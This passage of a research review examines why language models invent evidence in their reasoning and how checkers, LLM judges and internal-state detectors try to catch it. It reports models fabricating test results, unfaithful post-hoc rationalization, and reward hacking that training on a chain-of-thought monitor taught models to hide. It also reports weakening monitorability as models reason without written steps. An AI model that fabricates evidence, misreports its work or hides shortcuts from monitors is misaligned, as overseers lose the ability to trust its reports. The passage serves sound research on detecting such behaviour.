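The opposite problem appeared when the models couldn't work out the answer themselves. In a second task, they had to look up the energies of molecules, and the lookup tool sometimes returned a wrong value. They used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases where the researchers could tell whether they had used it. When the first lookup was wrong, accuracy fell to between 2% and 4% for every model. A log check would not flag those answers, since the tool did return the values.

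It is hard to tell whether an agent checked its work, even with the full trace. Adeniji and colleagues' program counted any repeated calculation as a check, including those by models stuck in a loop. It agreed with a human reviewer on 83% of traces, but most traces contained no check, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. Its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.29. Two other people labelled a different sample without seeing the program's results, and their kappa was also 0.29. So the program is only part of the problem, since people also disagree about what counts as a check.

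Readers of a log also can't tell how an unfinished run would have ended. Nvidia's nemotron-3-ultra answered correctly in 83.1% of 1,000 arithmetic runs, but 79 runs reached the step limit. If all 79 had gone on to reach the correct answer, its accuracy would have been 91.0%. An agent stopped just after a bad result might have gone on to repeat the test, report the failure or invent a value.

In the lookup task, 359 of gpt-oss-20b's runs ended because the software serving the model failed to recognise its tool requests and returned them as ordinary text. In the runs without planted errors, counting these failures as wrong answers lowered the model's accuracy from 97% to 52%. A log of only completed calls would omit these requests, so the log needs to include what the model wrote as well as what the harness ran.

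## Why models invent evidence

A checker can catch an invented repeat or flame test without knowing what produced it, but finding the cause is harder. Researchers have offered five main explanations: the model can't read the input precisely, it fills gaps with details that usually accompany its answer, it mistakes its own earlier text for part of the prompt, it chooses an answer first and then constructs reasons for it, or its training rewarded this kind of writing.

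### Misreading the input

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each token with a number, so the model receives numbers instead of letters. Developers usually build the list by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. Common words end up as single tokens. This suits English, but it cuts DNA sequences at places that mean nothing to a biologist.

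The contig ACGTTGCAAGGCTTACGTT begins and ends with ACGTT. A tokenizer might split the beginning into ACG and TT, and the end into TAC and GTT. The two ends would then have no tokens in common, so the model could find the repeat only if it had learned how each token is spelled.

If misreading is the cause, invented evidence should often closely resemble the real input, become more common as inputs get longer, and disappear when the model gets the same information in a form it reads well. Some evidence supports all three predictions. Long and colleagues list "character fidelity loss" among the failures in *GenomeQA*, and the motif GGGCGG that Gemini 3 Pro reported differs by two letters from a stretch of the actual sequence. Hou and colleagues attribute the weak scores on completeness to the distance between the two ends, which is a problem of length as much as of tokens.

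Evidence on the third prediction comes from *Lost in Tokenization* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which six models answered questions about the function, metabolic pathway and cell location of proteins. The models received a protein's amino-acid sequence, a written description, or both. Software produced the descriptions by finding known domains in the sequence and looking up what similar proteins do. An LLM judge scored the answers.

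| Model | Sequence only | Both | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Intern-S1 | 43.3 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 40.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5 | 39.8 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Evolla | 59.9 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
| NatureLM | 6.8 | 38.9 | 39.5 |

These models got little from the raw sequence. DeepSeek-v3 and GPT-5 did slightly better with the sequence and a description than with the description alone, although Zhuang and colleagues conclude that adding the sequence consistently lowers the score. The test also favours the descriptions, because the known functions of a close relative can nearly give away the answer. The scores don't measure invented evidence.

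Their complaint about tokenization is also the opposite of the one above. They object that protein tokenizers cut sequences too finely, into single amino acids, so the model has to reassemble every motif from separate letters. Putting spaces between the letters could help tell the two problems apart. This should reduce invented motifs if the cause is merging letters into larger tokens, and should have no effect if the cuts were already too fine.

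Misreading can't explain the mirages. When Asadi and colleagues left out the image, there was nothing to misread.

### Filling gaps from association

Descriptions of complete phage genomes often mention terminal repeats, so a model that answers "complete" may also report a repeat.

A model that reports typical evidence without checking for it would often be right. Suppose 80 of 100 complete genomes have a repeat at their ends, and the model reports one every time. It would be right about those 80, and a reader who checked only them would conclude that the model had compared the ends. If this explanation is right, invented evidence will be the kind that usually accompanies the answer, and false claims will be concentrated in unusual inputs, which here are the other 20 genomes.

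Much of the evidence fits the idea that models invent evidence by association. Long and colleagues call the most common failure in their sample "sequence motif over-reliance". Gemini-3-flash listed the standard genes of a tailed phage and mistook another phage for the textbook example PhiX174. The mirages are the clearest case, because without an image the model can draw only on the question and what it has learned. Association may also account for part of Zhuang and colleagues' results. Given only the sequence, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10 on protein function but 78 on location in the cell, which has far fewer plausible answers to guess from.

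Typicality does not explain the invented links in graph colouring well, because the graphs were random and no link was more typical than another. Textbook graphs often join consecutive numbers, which might explain a false link between 6 and 7, but not why models invented that link so much more often than one between 0 and 1.

### Mistaking its own text for the prompt

Each word a model writes joins the prompt in a single stream of input for the next word. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may not properly separate the prompt from their own reasoning. The prompt's list of real links stayed in context throughout, yet the models still added to it. A trace might consider what would follow if 6 and 7 were linked, and a later step might then treat that link as given. Heyman and Zylberberg propose marking every token as prompt or reasoning, much as models already mark each token's position.

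This is a conjecture from their discussion, and they did not test it experimentally. If it is right, a slip or supposition will come before the false claim, and deleting that earlier text will prevent the claim. Gemini-3-flash's answer about the phage genome fits this pattern, since its displayed reasoning first mentions looking for terminal repeats and its final analysis then cites them as found. But that is one example, and the displayed reasoning was probably a summary.

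There is also some evidence against it. Li and colleagues took cases where the question and the trace named the same chemical group, and measured how much attention the model gave each mention while writing its answer. Chem-R gave the mention in the question 20 times as much attention as the one in the trace, and ChemDFM-R gave it 4 times as much. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but these models clearly didn't treat the two mentions alike.

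The explanation is weakest for false claims with little text before them, such as a one-line description of a missing image. It also doesn't predict that false links will cluster on the last vertices. Heyman and Zylberberg account for that clustering with a separate conjecture about high-numbered items.

### Choosing the answer first

A model may settle on an answer first and then write reasons that support it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues call this implicit post-hoc rationalization in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026). They looked for it by asking pairs of questions in which one answer must be yes and the other no, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A.

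Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the printed example, it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

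Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on questions of that kind. All the models in the table are from 2024 or 2025, so the rates describe older models, not current ones.

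| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rates could be partly noise. Sonnet's 0.04% rate represents two pairs, and Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that around 2% of their data may still be ambiguous. An earlier, looser filter for ambiguous questions produced rates of 3.2% to 19.6%.

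In many unfaithful pairs, the model changed the facts. For example, it might give a film different release dates in its two answers, so that both supported the same verdict. One explanation is that the model fabricated evidence to fit the verdict. Another is that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls, and it may then reason faithfully from them. Arcuschin and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that recall explains all the cases. In a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model kept its facts and changed only the argument, which a difference in recall can't explain. Probes could also partly predict the model's lean towards yes or no from its activations before it had written any reasoning. However, in a median of 52% of unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed, and there a difference in recall is harder to rule out.

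A larger thinking budget sometimes led to more invention. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, Sonnet 3.7 gave at least one "unknown" response on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and on some of those questions the model made up reasons for a yes or a no in its longer traces.

GPT-4's false objections to graph colourings look similar. In the critiques that Stechly and colleagues examined, GPT-4 never invented a vertex, but it did invent edges that would have justified its verdict that the colouring was wrong.

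Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a clearer case from earlier research. A prompt set a trigonometry problem and included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which leads to 4 because 4/5 is 0.8. An analysis of the model's internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get the 0.8, so the evidence that the answer came first doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

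Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a trace to count as an explanation. The steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the trace must disclose every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They also distinguish rationalization from two other failures that readers can confuse with it. In silent error correction, the model fixes a mistake without comment, as when a trace gives a triangle's longest side as 16 and later uses the correct 13. With a latent shortcut, the model reaches the answer by a method the trace leaves out. For example, one model added 36 and 59 partly by something like a lookup table, but when asked how, it described carrying digits.

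One proposed explanation for the mismatch between a model's computation and its trace is that the model computes many things in parallel, often with several routes to the same answer, while the trace can only present one sequence of steps. Proponents of this explanation acknowledge that most of the evidence for it comes from small models.

Rationalization is a poor explanation for reasoning models' graph-colouring errors, since these became more common on graphs where the most frequently invented link decided the answer. This would be explained by a view that Barez and colleagues discuss, that models need their written steps to reach an answer on hard problems and so can't write all of those steps after reaching it.

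### What training rewards

A reward that depends only on the answer can't penalise invented evidence when the answer is right, as the chemistry models showed. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) extend this argument, without testing it, to rewards that also consider how the reasoning looks. They argue that a real derivation and a convincing imitation get the same score, so training will favour whichever is easier to produce.

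Training may also teach a model false statements that it made up itself. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested this on six open models with two sets of questions, one about stories and one of general trivia. They trained each model by reinforcement learning on 3,609 questions per set, rewarding only the final answer. They extracted false statements from the reasoning in responses that had correct final answers. For example, a response might correctly name Mount Everest as the highest mountain but place it in Arizona in its reasoning.

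They turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question whose four options were all false, one being the model's own invention. They then gave these questions to copies of the model saved during training and calculated

memorization score = average recall after the reward − recall just before it

where recall is the share of questions on which the model picks its own invention. If that share was 40% before the reward and averaged 45% afterwards, the score is 5 points. As a control, they did the same with false statements from questions that the model never trained on.

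The average score was 4.83 points for rewarded inventions and 0.17 for the control. All six models showed the effect on both sets, and it persisted through a second round of training. When "none of the above" was an option, the share of questions on which models chose it fell by an average of 7.23 points after the reward.

Inventions that the model retracted in the same trace scored almost the same as those it let stand, within 0.2 points. This matters because reasoning models learn to propose ideas and then reject them, which is useful in mathematics but here gives training more false statements to reinforce.

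The effect was largest on hard questions, probably because of how the training method scales rewards. It compares each response with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem, and each earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If six are right, each of those six has an advantage of 0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces everything in that response, including any false statements, more than four times as strongly.

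The result has limits. Picking a false statement from a list is easier than writing it unprompted, although the models also became more likely to write the rewarded inventions. The models never practised the control questions, so reward was not the only difference. A tighter comparison would use false statements from right and wrong responses to the same question. The experiment also concerns facts about the world, and a memorized error about Everest is quite different from an invented repeat in a new piece of DNA.

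Training on answers better explains why models keep inventing evidence than why they start. The model Chem-R was built from already invented chemical groups before any chemistry training. Arcuschin and colleagues found a higher rate of unfaithful pairs in Llama 3.1 70B, which had only been trained to predict text (3.25%), than in the closely related Llama 3.3 70B, which had been trained as an assistant (2.09%).

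### Telling the explanations apart

All five explanations could apply to the phage genome. Gemini-3-flash may have been unable to compare the ends, and may have reported a repeat because complete genomes often have one. It may have treated its own mention of a search as a result, and written the sentence to support an answer it had already chosen. Its training may also have rewarded confident reasons over admissions of doubt. Any of these could have produced the same sentence, so the sentence alone doesn't show which ones apply.

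Experiments could separate some of them:

| Change | Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the claim so that it denies the repeat | The model still answers "complete" | The answer came first, or had other support |
| Edit the DNA so that the ends really match | The claim stays the same, word for word | The claim didn't come from reading the ends |
| Remove the DNA | The model still reports a repeat | Association is enough to produce the claim |
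| Supply both ends, copied out next to each other | The model stops reporting a repeat | It had been unable to read or compare them |

If the model still reported a repeat when shown two short, different ends, misreading would be an unlikely explanation. A researcher could test for confusion with the model's own text by deleting the earlier passages about repeats. They could test the role of training by comparing versions of the model trained with different rewards, as Li and colleagues did with Chem-R.

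Barez and colleagues point out that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's behaviour could change for that reason alone. Li and colleagues used synonyms as a control, which partly deals with this problem. None of the cases has results from all four experiments in the table.

### Whether the models are lying

A false statement is a lie only if the model had information that it was false when writing it and made it because of what a reader would then believe. Shi and colleagues ask for evidence that behaviour changes under different incentives. Such a change, for example fewer false claims when a reader can check them, could be evidence for the second condition.

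Some cases come close to the first condition. Arcuschin and colleagues gave models problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition. On one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example with *n* = 2, found that it failed, and claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The trace contains no such examination. In a separate chat, the same model judged the step invalid. This shows that it could recognise the fault when asked, but not that it recognised it while writing.

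Models also invent evidence when a tool fails. The status line that Sethi and colleagues tested also worked, unchanged, in three other agent frameworks, so the model could evidently tell that the tool had failed. But the lack of a prompt to report the failure explains the invented evidence at least as well as an intent to mislead does.

Internal evidence doesn't settle whether models are lying either. The probes that Ben-Levi and colleagues trained could often distinguish mirage-like replies from others, with up to 85% accuracy from some parts of one model. But the difference in the model's activations could reflect only a weak response to the image. The invented 0.8 is stronger evidence because it shows the model working backwards, but people do this without lying. Barez and colleagues cite psychological research in which people gave plausible but wrong reasons for their own choices, unaware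 of the real ones.

Arcuschin and colleagues write that the selective changes of fact suggest "deliberate rationalization". The changes are systematic, but a learned bias towards answering "no" would also make them so. OpenAI likewise calls o3's false claims about its work "deceptive", but it uses that label for any misrepresentation, whatever the cause.

Barez and colleagues cite research that comes closer to meeting the second condition. When developers included a monitor of the reasoning in the reward, models learned to write harmless-looking traces while still carrying out forbidden strategies. Training could have produced this by selecting whatever escaped the penalty, without the model representing anyone's beliefs. The evidence on invented repeats, chemical groups, links, images and tool results is further from meeting the condition. A direct test would compare how often a model invents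 a result for the same failed tool when told that the user can see the log and when told that nobody can.

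## Checking a trace when no exact test exists

A string search or a substructure match can't settle every claim in a trace. Suppose a model writes this about a protein: "Residue 431 is a histidine. It probably binds zinc, as it does in related enzymes, so the protein needs zinc to work." A checker would split the text into claims, decide which ones it can check, then look for evidence on each of those and give a verdict.

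| Claim | Where the evidence would be | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Residue 431 is a histidine | The sequence | A computation |
| The same residue binds zinc in related enzymes | Published papers | Which enzymes count as related |
| Residue 431 binds zinc | A database entry or an experiment | Whether anyone has studied this protein |
| The protein needs zinc to work | The other claims, plus general biochemistry | Whether the inference is sound |

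Even splitting the text into claims takes judgment. If a checker drops the word "probably", a guess becomes an assertion, but if it keeps the word, almost no evidence could refute the claim. Reasoning models also raise ideas and then reject them, so a checker that extracts single sentences may count a rejected idea as a claim.

The result also depends on what the checker tests. If it tests only the histidine, it will find no errors in this trace, even if nothing in the protein binds zinc. A checker that also looks for evidence of zinc binding may miss the relevant paper or find one about a different enzyme.

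Precision and recall measure how well a checker finds false claims. Precision is the share of the claims it flags that are false, and recall is the share of the false claims that it flags. Suppose a set of traces contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and a checker flags 12 claims, 6 of them false. Its precision is 6/12, or 50%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%.

Precision falls when false claims are rare. This checker wrongly flagged 6 of the 90 true claims. If it does equally well on 1,000 claims with only 10 false ones, it will catch 6 of the false claims but also flag 66 true ones, so its precision will be 8%.

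### Supported, refuted or unverifiable

LLM judges can carry out every step of this procedure. Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, built a framework called Schema that uses them to check the reasoning of scientific agents. One model extracts the factual claims from a trace and removes the hedges. Software then looks for evidence in four places in turn: the passages behind the question, a graph of related concepts, the web and the research literature. It stops at the first place that returns anything. A separate model reads that evidence and gives one of three verdicts:

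| Verdict | Meaning | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence backs the claim | 0 |
| Unverifiable | The evidence doesn't settle it | 0.5 |
| Refuted | The evidence contradicts it | 1 |

"Unverifiable" is a useful verdict, because without it a judge has to treat a claim it can't find in its sources as either true or invented. But the verdict covers different cases. The claim may be a fabrication that nobody has written about, or a true but obscure fact. The search may also have stopped too early, because it ends at the first vaguely relevant passage, even if a later source would have settled the question.

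The penalty of 0.5 has a large effect on the results. Schema tested ten models on two sets of biomedical questions, and two of them did equally well on the questions about proteins:

| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.1% | 6.8% | 0.353 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59.2% | 8.6% | 0.179 |

Feng and colleagues use this pair to show that equally accurate models can differ sharply in the quality of their reasoning. They report that DeepSeek-V4-Flash also does worse on a version of the severity score that gives more weight to concepts with many links in the graph, but it has the lower hallucination rate. If that rate is the share of claims refuted, and severity is a plain average of the penalties, about 57% of DeepSeek's claims were unverifiable, compared with 19% of GPT-5.4-mini's. DeepSeek may have fabricated more claims, or the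 search may have missed the evidence for more of them.

For the same reason, I am cautious about their broader finding that severity is only weakly related to accuracy. That finding fits the chemistry results, where right answers often came with false claims, but it could partly come from how easy the claims were to look up.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether false claims caused wrong answers. They took 141 protein questions that one agent had answered wrongly, replaced false claims in its trace with corrections, and let the agent continue from there. It then got 65 right (46%). Some of these successes may be luck, because the agent rewrites everything after the edit and the system keeps trying new edits until one works or its budget runs out. The test also excluded questions the agent had first answered correctly, so it can't show how many of those answers depended on false claims.

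Models used as judges can invent evidence too, as GPT-4 did when it criticised graph colourings. Reading the reasoning doesn't always help. In a simulated security test, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of another model's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

### Finding and correcting errors about molecules

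To measure how good a judge is, researchers need text in which experts have already marked the errors. *MOLERR2FIX* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) collected five models' descriptions of 525 molecules. Chemists marked 1,193 errors in the descriptions, then explained and corrected each one. The most common type, a wrong functional group or substituent, made up 27% of the errors.

The benchmark has four stages. In the first two, a model must identify the types of error in a description from a list of six and mark the passages that contain them. In the last two, it receives the faulty passage and must explain the error and correct it. GPT-4o judges whether the model's text means the same as the expert's. The table includes the best score at each stage by a general-purpose model given no worked examples in the prompt. All figures are percentages.

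| Model | Error types: recall | Error types: precision | Passages located | Errors explained | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 76.8 | 58.7 | 41.1 | 21.6 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 49.8 | 35.4 | 13.7 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 35.0 | 58.3 | 50.2 | 15.2 | 4.5 |
| o4-mini | 44.8 | 53.9 | 24.1 | 43.1 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.2 | 54.4 | 27.9 | 10.0 | 12.5 |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Their precision is better than guessing, but not by much. The descriptions average 2.27 errors each, so a model that named error types at random would be correct as much as 38% of the time. Every description also contains at least one error, so the benchmark can't show how often a model would report errors in a correct one.

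High recall alone means little. ChemLLM-chat-DPO, a small chemistry model, had a recall of 100% and a precision of 4.2%, which suggests that it reported every type of error every time. (Even that strategy should give a precision of at least 17% under the published definition, so the 4.2% is hard to explain.)

The scores for locating errors overstate the models' ability. A faulty passage counts as located if the text marked by both the model and the expert is at least half of the text marked by either. The average faulty passage has 420 characters and the average description has 652, so highlighting the whole description would give an overlap of 64% for a typical error. No model averaged more than 49%, even with worked examples.

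Correction scores may be too low, since a model can fix an error differently from the expert. Still, o4-mini matched the expert's explanation for 43% of errors and the expert's correction for under 4%, so a judge's plausible explanation of an error is weak evidence that the judge could correct it.

GPT-4o was especially poor at noticing miscounted parts (12.7% F1, a score that combines precision and recall) and wrongly numbered positions (7.9%). Code can check many such claims exactly, so it makes sense to check counts and positions with a program and use the judge for the rest.

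### Detectors that look inside the model

Other detectors look for signs of a problem in the model's internal states or style, rather than comparing its claims with evidence.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, proposed an early example called the reasoning score. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the state at any layer into a prediction of the next token, as if the model had stopped there. The reasoning score measures how much these predictions still change in the later layers:

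R = average over tokens and later layers of JSD(final prediction, prediction at that layer)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and, measured in bits, 1 when they do not overlap. If a later layer gives "zinc" 90% and "iron" 10%, the divergence is 0 when the final layer gives the same probabilities and about 0.53 when it reverses them.

Sun and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign of shallow pattern-matching and a higher one as a sign of deeper reasoning. To test this, they added irrelevant remarks to maths problems. Steps where a remark misled a 7-billion-parameter model scored lower than other steps. But very high scores often marked steps where the model replaced correct work with an error.

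The score fluctuated more in the early steps of hallucinated traces. Fluctuation was measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 2 give 0, while 1, 4 and 1 give 0.71. In the later steps of these traces, attention to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores was also higher.

The score measures how a model produced a step, which is only indirectly related to whether the step is true. A model can recall a correct fact with little late processing, or produce a false claim after a lot of it. The method also needs access to the model's layers, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

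*Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how stable the model's answer is. The method adds a little random noise to the model's internal state at the end of the trace, then has the model write its answer from there. If 9 of 10 noisy runs give the original answer, its stability is 0.9. Semantic entropy also measures disagreement between answers, but it does so by sampling whole responses.

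Repeating this for every new question would be slow, so a small trained add-on instead places internal states close together when they lead to the same answer and far apart when they don't. An existing detector then reads the rearranged states. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this method reached a detection performance of 86.64%.

Zhang and colleagues treat hallucination as a property of the answer, and they found that including the trace sometimes made ordinary detectors worse. The method does not judge the steps in a trace, so a stable answer with invented reasons would pass. Chem-R's right answers are probably often like this, since they rarely changed when researchers altered the chemical groups in the trace.

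### Hiding the answer from the detector

A detector that reads a whole trace may get most of its information from the last line. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* with two controls. FORCE replaces the final answer in every response with the correct one, and REMOVE deletes the steps that announce an answer. Both leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged, so a detector that relies on that reasoning should do about equally well under either.

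They tested seven existing detectors and one of their own, TRACT, on four benchmarks and five models, with ten sampled traces for each question. They scored the detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The table covers traces from one model, Gemma-3-27B.

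| Detector | Object-tracking puzzles: FORCE | Object-tracking puzzles: REMOVE | Science questions: FORCE | Science questions: REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition of the answer | 50.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Agreement in meaning | 50.0 | 62.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Similarity of the text | 57.0 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| RACE | 76.2 | 54.7 | 24.3 | 59.0 |
| TRACT | 77.0 | 77.0 | 73.9 | 73.9 |

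The detectors that measure repetition and agreement score exactly 50% under FORCE because all ten answers are then the same, leaving them nothing to compare. The result for RACE is more damaging because RACE is meant to assess reasoning. On the science questions with the correct answer inserted, it did much worse than guessing, so it tended to rate responses that had originally been right as more suspicious than those that had been wrong. Detectors based on text similarity were fairly stable here, but weak.

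TRACT uses eleven simple measurements of style. Among other things, it counts question marks and words per step, tracks whether hedging increases, and compares the vocabulary of the ten traces. It is based on the idea that a model's reasoning tends to wander instead of settling down when the model can't solve the problem.

TRACT is stable partly because, before measuring anything, it discards the lines that announce an answer. Its accuracy is better evidence than its stability that style carries some information, but its AUC on the tracking puzzles ranged from 84.1% for Nemotron-30B to 44.6% for Amazon's Nova Pro.

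Style is a poor way to detect evidence that a model invents confidently. TRACT treats increasing hedging as a warning sign, so by that measure Gemini-3-flash's increasingly certain reasoning about PhiX174 would look better than a trace in which the model rightly began to doubt itself.

### Detecting wrong answers and detecting false evidence

Even the sanity checks don't test whether a detector finds false evidence. Zollicoffer and colleagues kept the original labels, which depend on whether the model's answer was right. A trace with invented facts and a right answer therefore counts as good, and a detector that flags it loses points. Zhang and colleagues also aim to predict whether the answer is true, and Sun and colleagues study false reasoning that leads to a faulty conclusion.

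When Chem-R wrote molecules from descriptions, 59% of its answers were wrong and 35% of its traces contained a fabricated group, but only 22% of responses had both problems. A perfect detector of wrong answers would therefore detect fabricated groups with a recall of 63% (22/35) and a precision of 37% (22/59). Flagging responses at random would have a precision of 35%.

So a detector could have an AUC of 100% on wrong answers and still be almost useless for finding invented chemical groups. Wrong answers and false evidence will overlap more in tasks where false evidence usually leads to a wrong answer, but measuring that overlap requires labeling the claims themselves. The mirage probes have a related weakness, because their labels are only a proxy for whether the model used the image.

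### When a check becomes a training signal

Once developers have a check, they may want to use it in training, but the model could then learn to satisfy it in a way they didn't intend.

*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that GPT-4o could catch the stronger o3-mini cheating on coding tasks by reading its reasoning. Adding such a monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when the training pressure was low. But such training can also teach models to hide their cheating, as it did in research that Barez and colleagues cite.

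Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a more recent example. In a small training run, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

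If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who only searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that the problem was going away. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the rate of mentions stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

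A penalty on what a model discloses works very differently from a reward for true claims, such as the one used to train Chem-R-Faithful:

| What the model does | Penalty for mentioning a shortcut | Reward for claims that match the record |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut and admits it | Penalised | Rewarded, since the admission is true |
| Takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it | Not penalised | No reward |
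| Takes a shortcut and reports a test that never ran | Not penalised | No reward, or a penalty |

Under the disclosure penalty, a model can score higher by deleting a sentence. The other reward gives no credit for omissions, and it can lower the score for fabricated evidence, but only if the checker has the input or a log to compare it with.

A model rewarded for true claims could reword its claims to escape the checker, as Chem-R-Faithful may have done, or fill its trace with safe, trivial statements. When the checker is an LLM judge, even a false claim earns the reward if the judge accepts it. Schema is an evaluation, not a training method, but training on its penalties would teach a model to be vague when it is unsure. A specific claim with a 30% chance of being supported, and otherwise refuted, has an expected penalty of 0.7, while a claim that nobody can look up has a penalty of 0.5.

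Sun and colleagues turned their detector into a reward that favours deep but not excessive reasoning at each step. They report better accuracy than with ordinary training on answers. However, once a model has been trained to get good reasoning scores, those scores may no longer reveal much about it, so a fair test of its honesty needs a different check.

### Less written reasoning to check

All of these methods except the checks on answers need a trace, and models can increasingly solve problems without writing one. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student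 an estimated 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was an estimated 6 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that this will continue. Models that predict text better before any further training are also better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down, so this ability grows as developers build stronger models.

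AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep doing this over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models omit content without being told to. Checking each claim can't detect such an omission, because every remaining claim may be true.

When a model writes no intermediate steps, a checker has only the answer and any reasons the model gives. It therefore helps to ask for reasons that a program can test, such as a copy of the sequence at each end of a DNA fragment.
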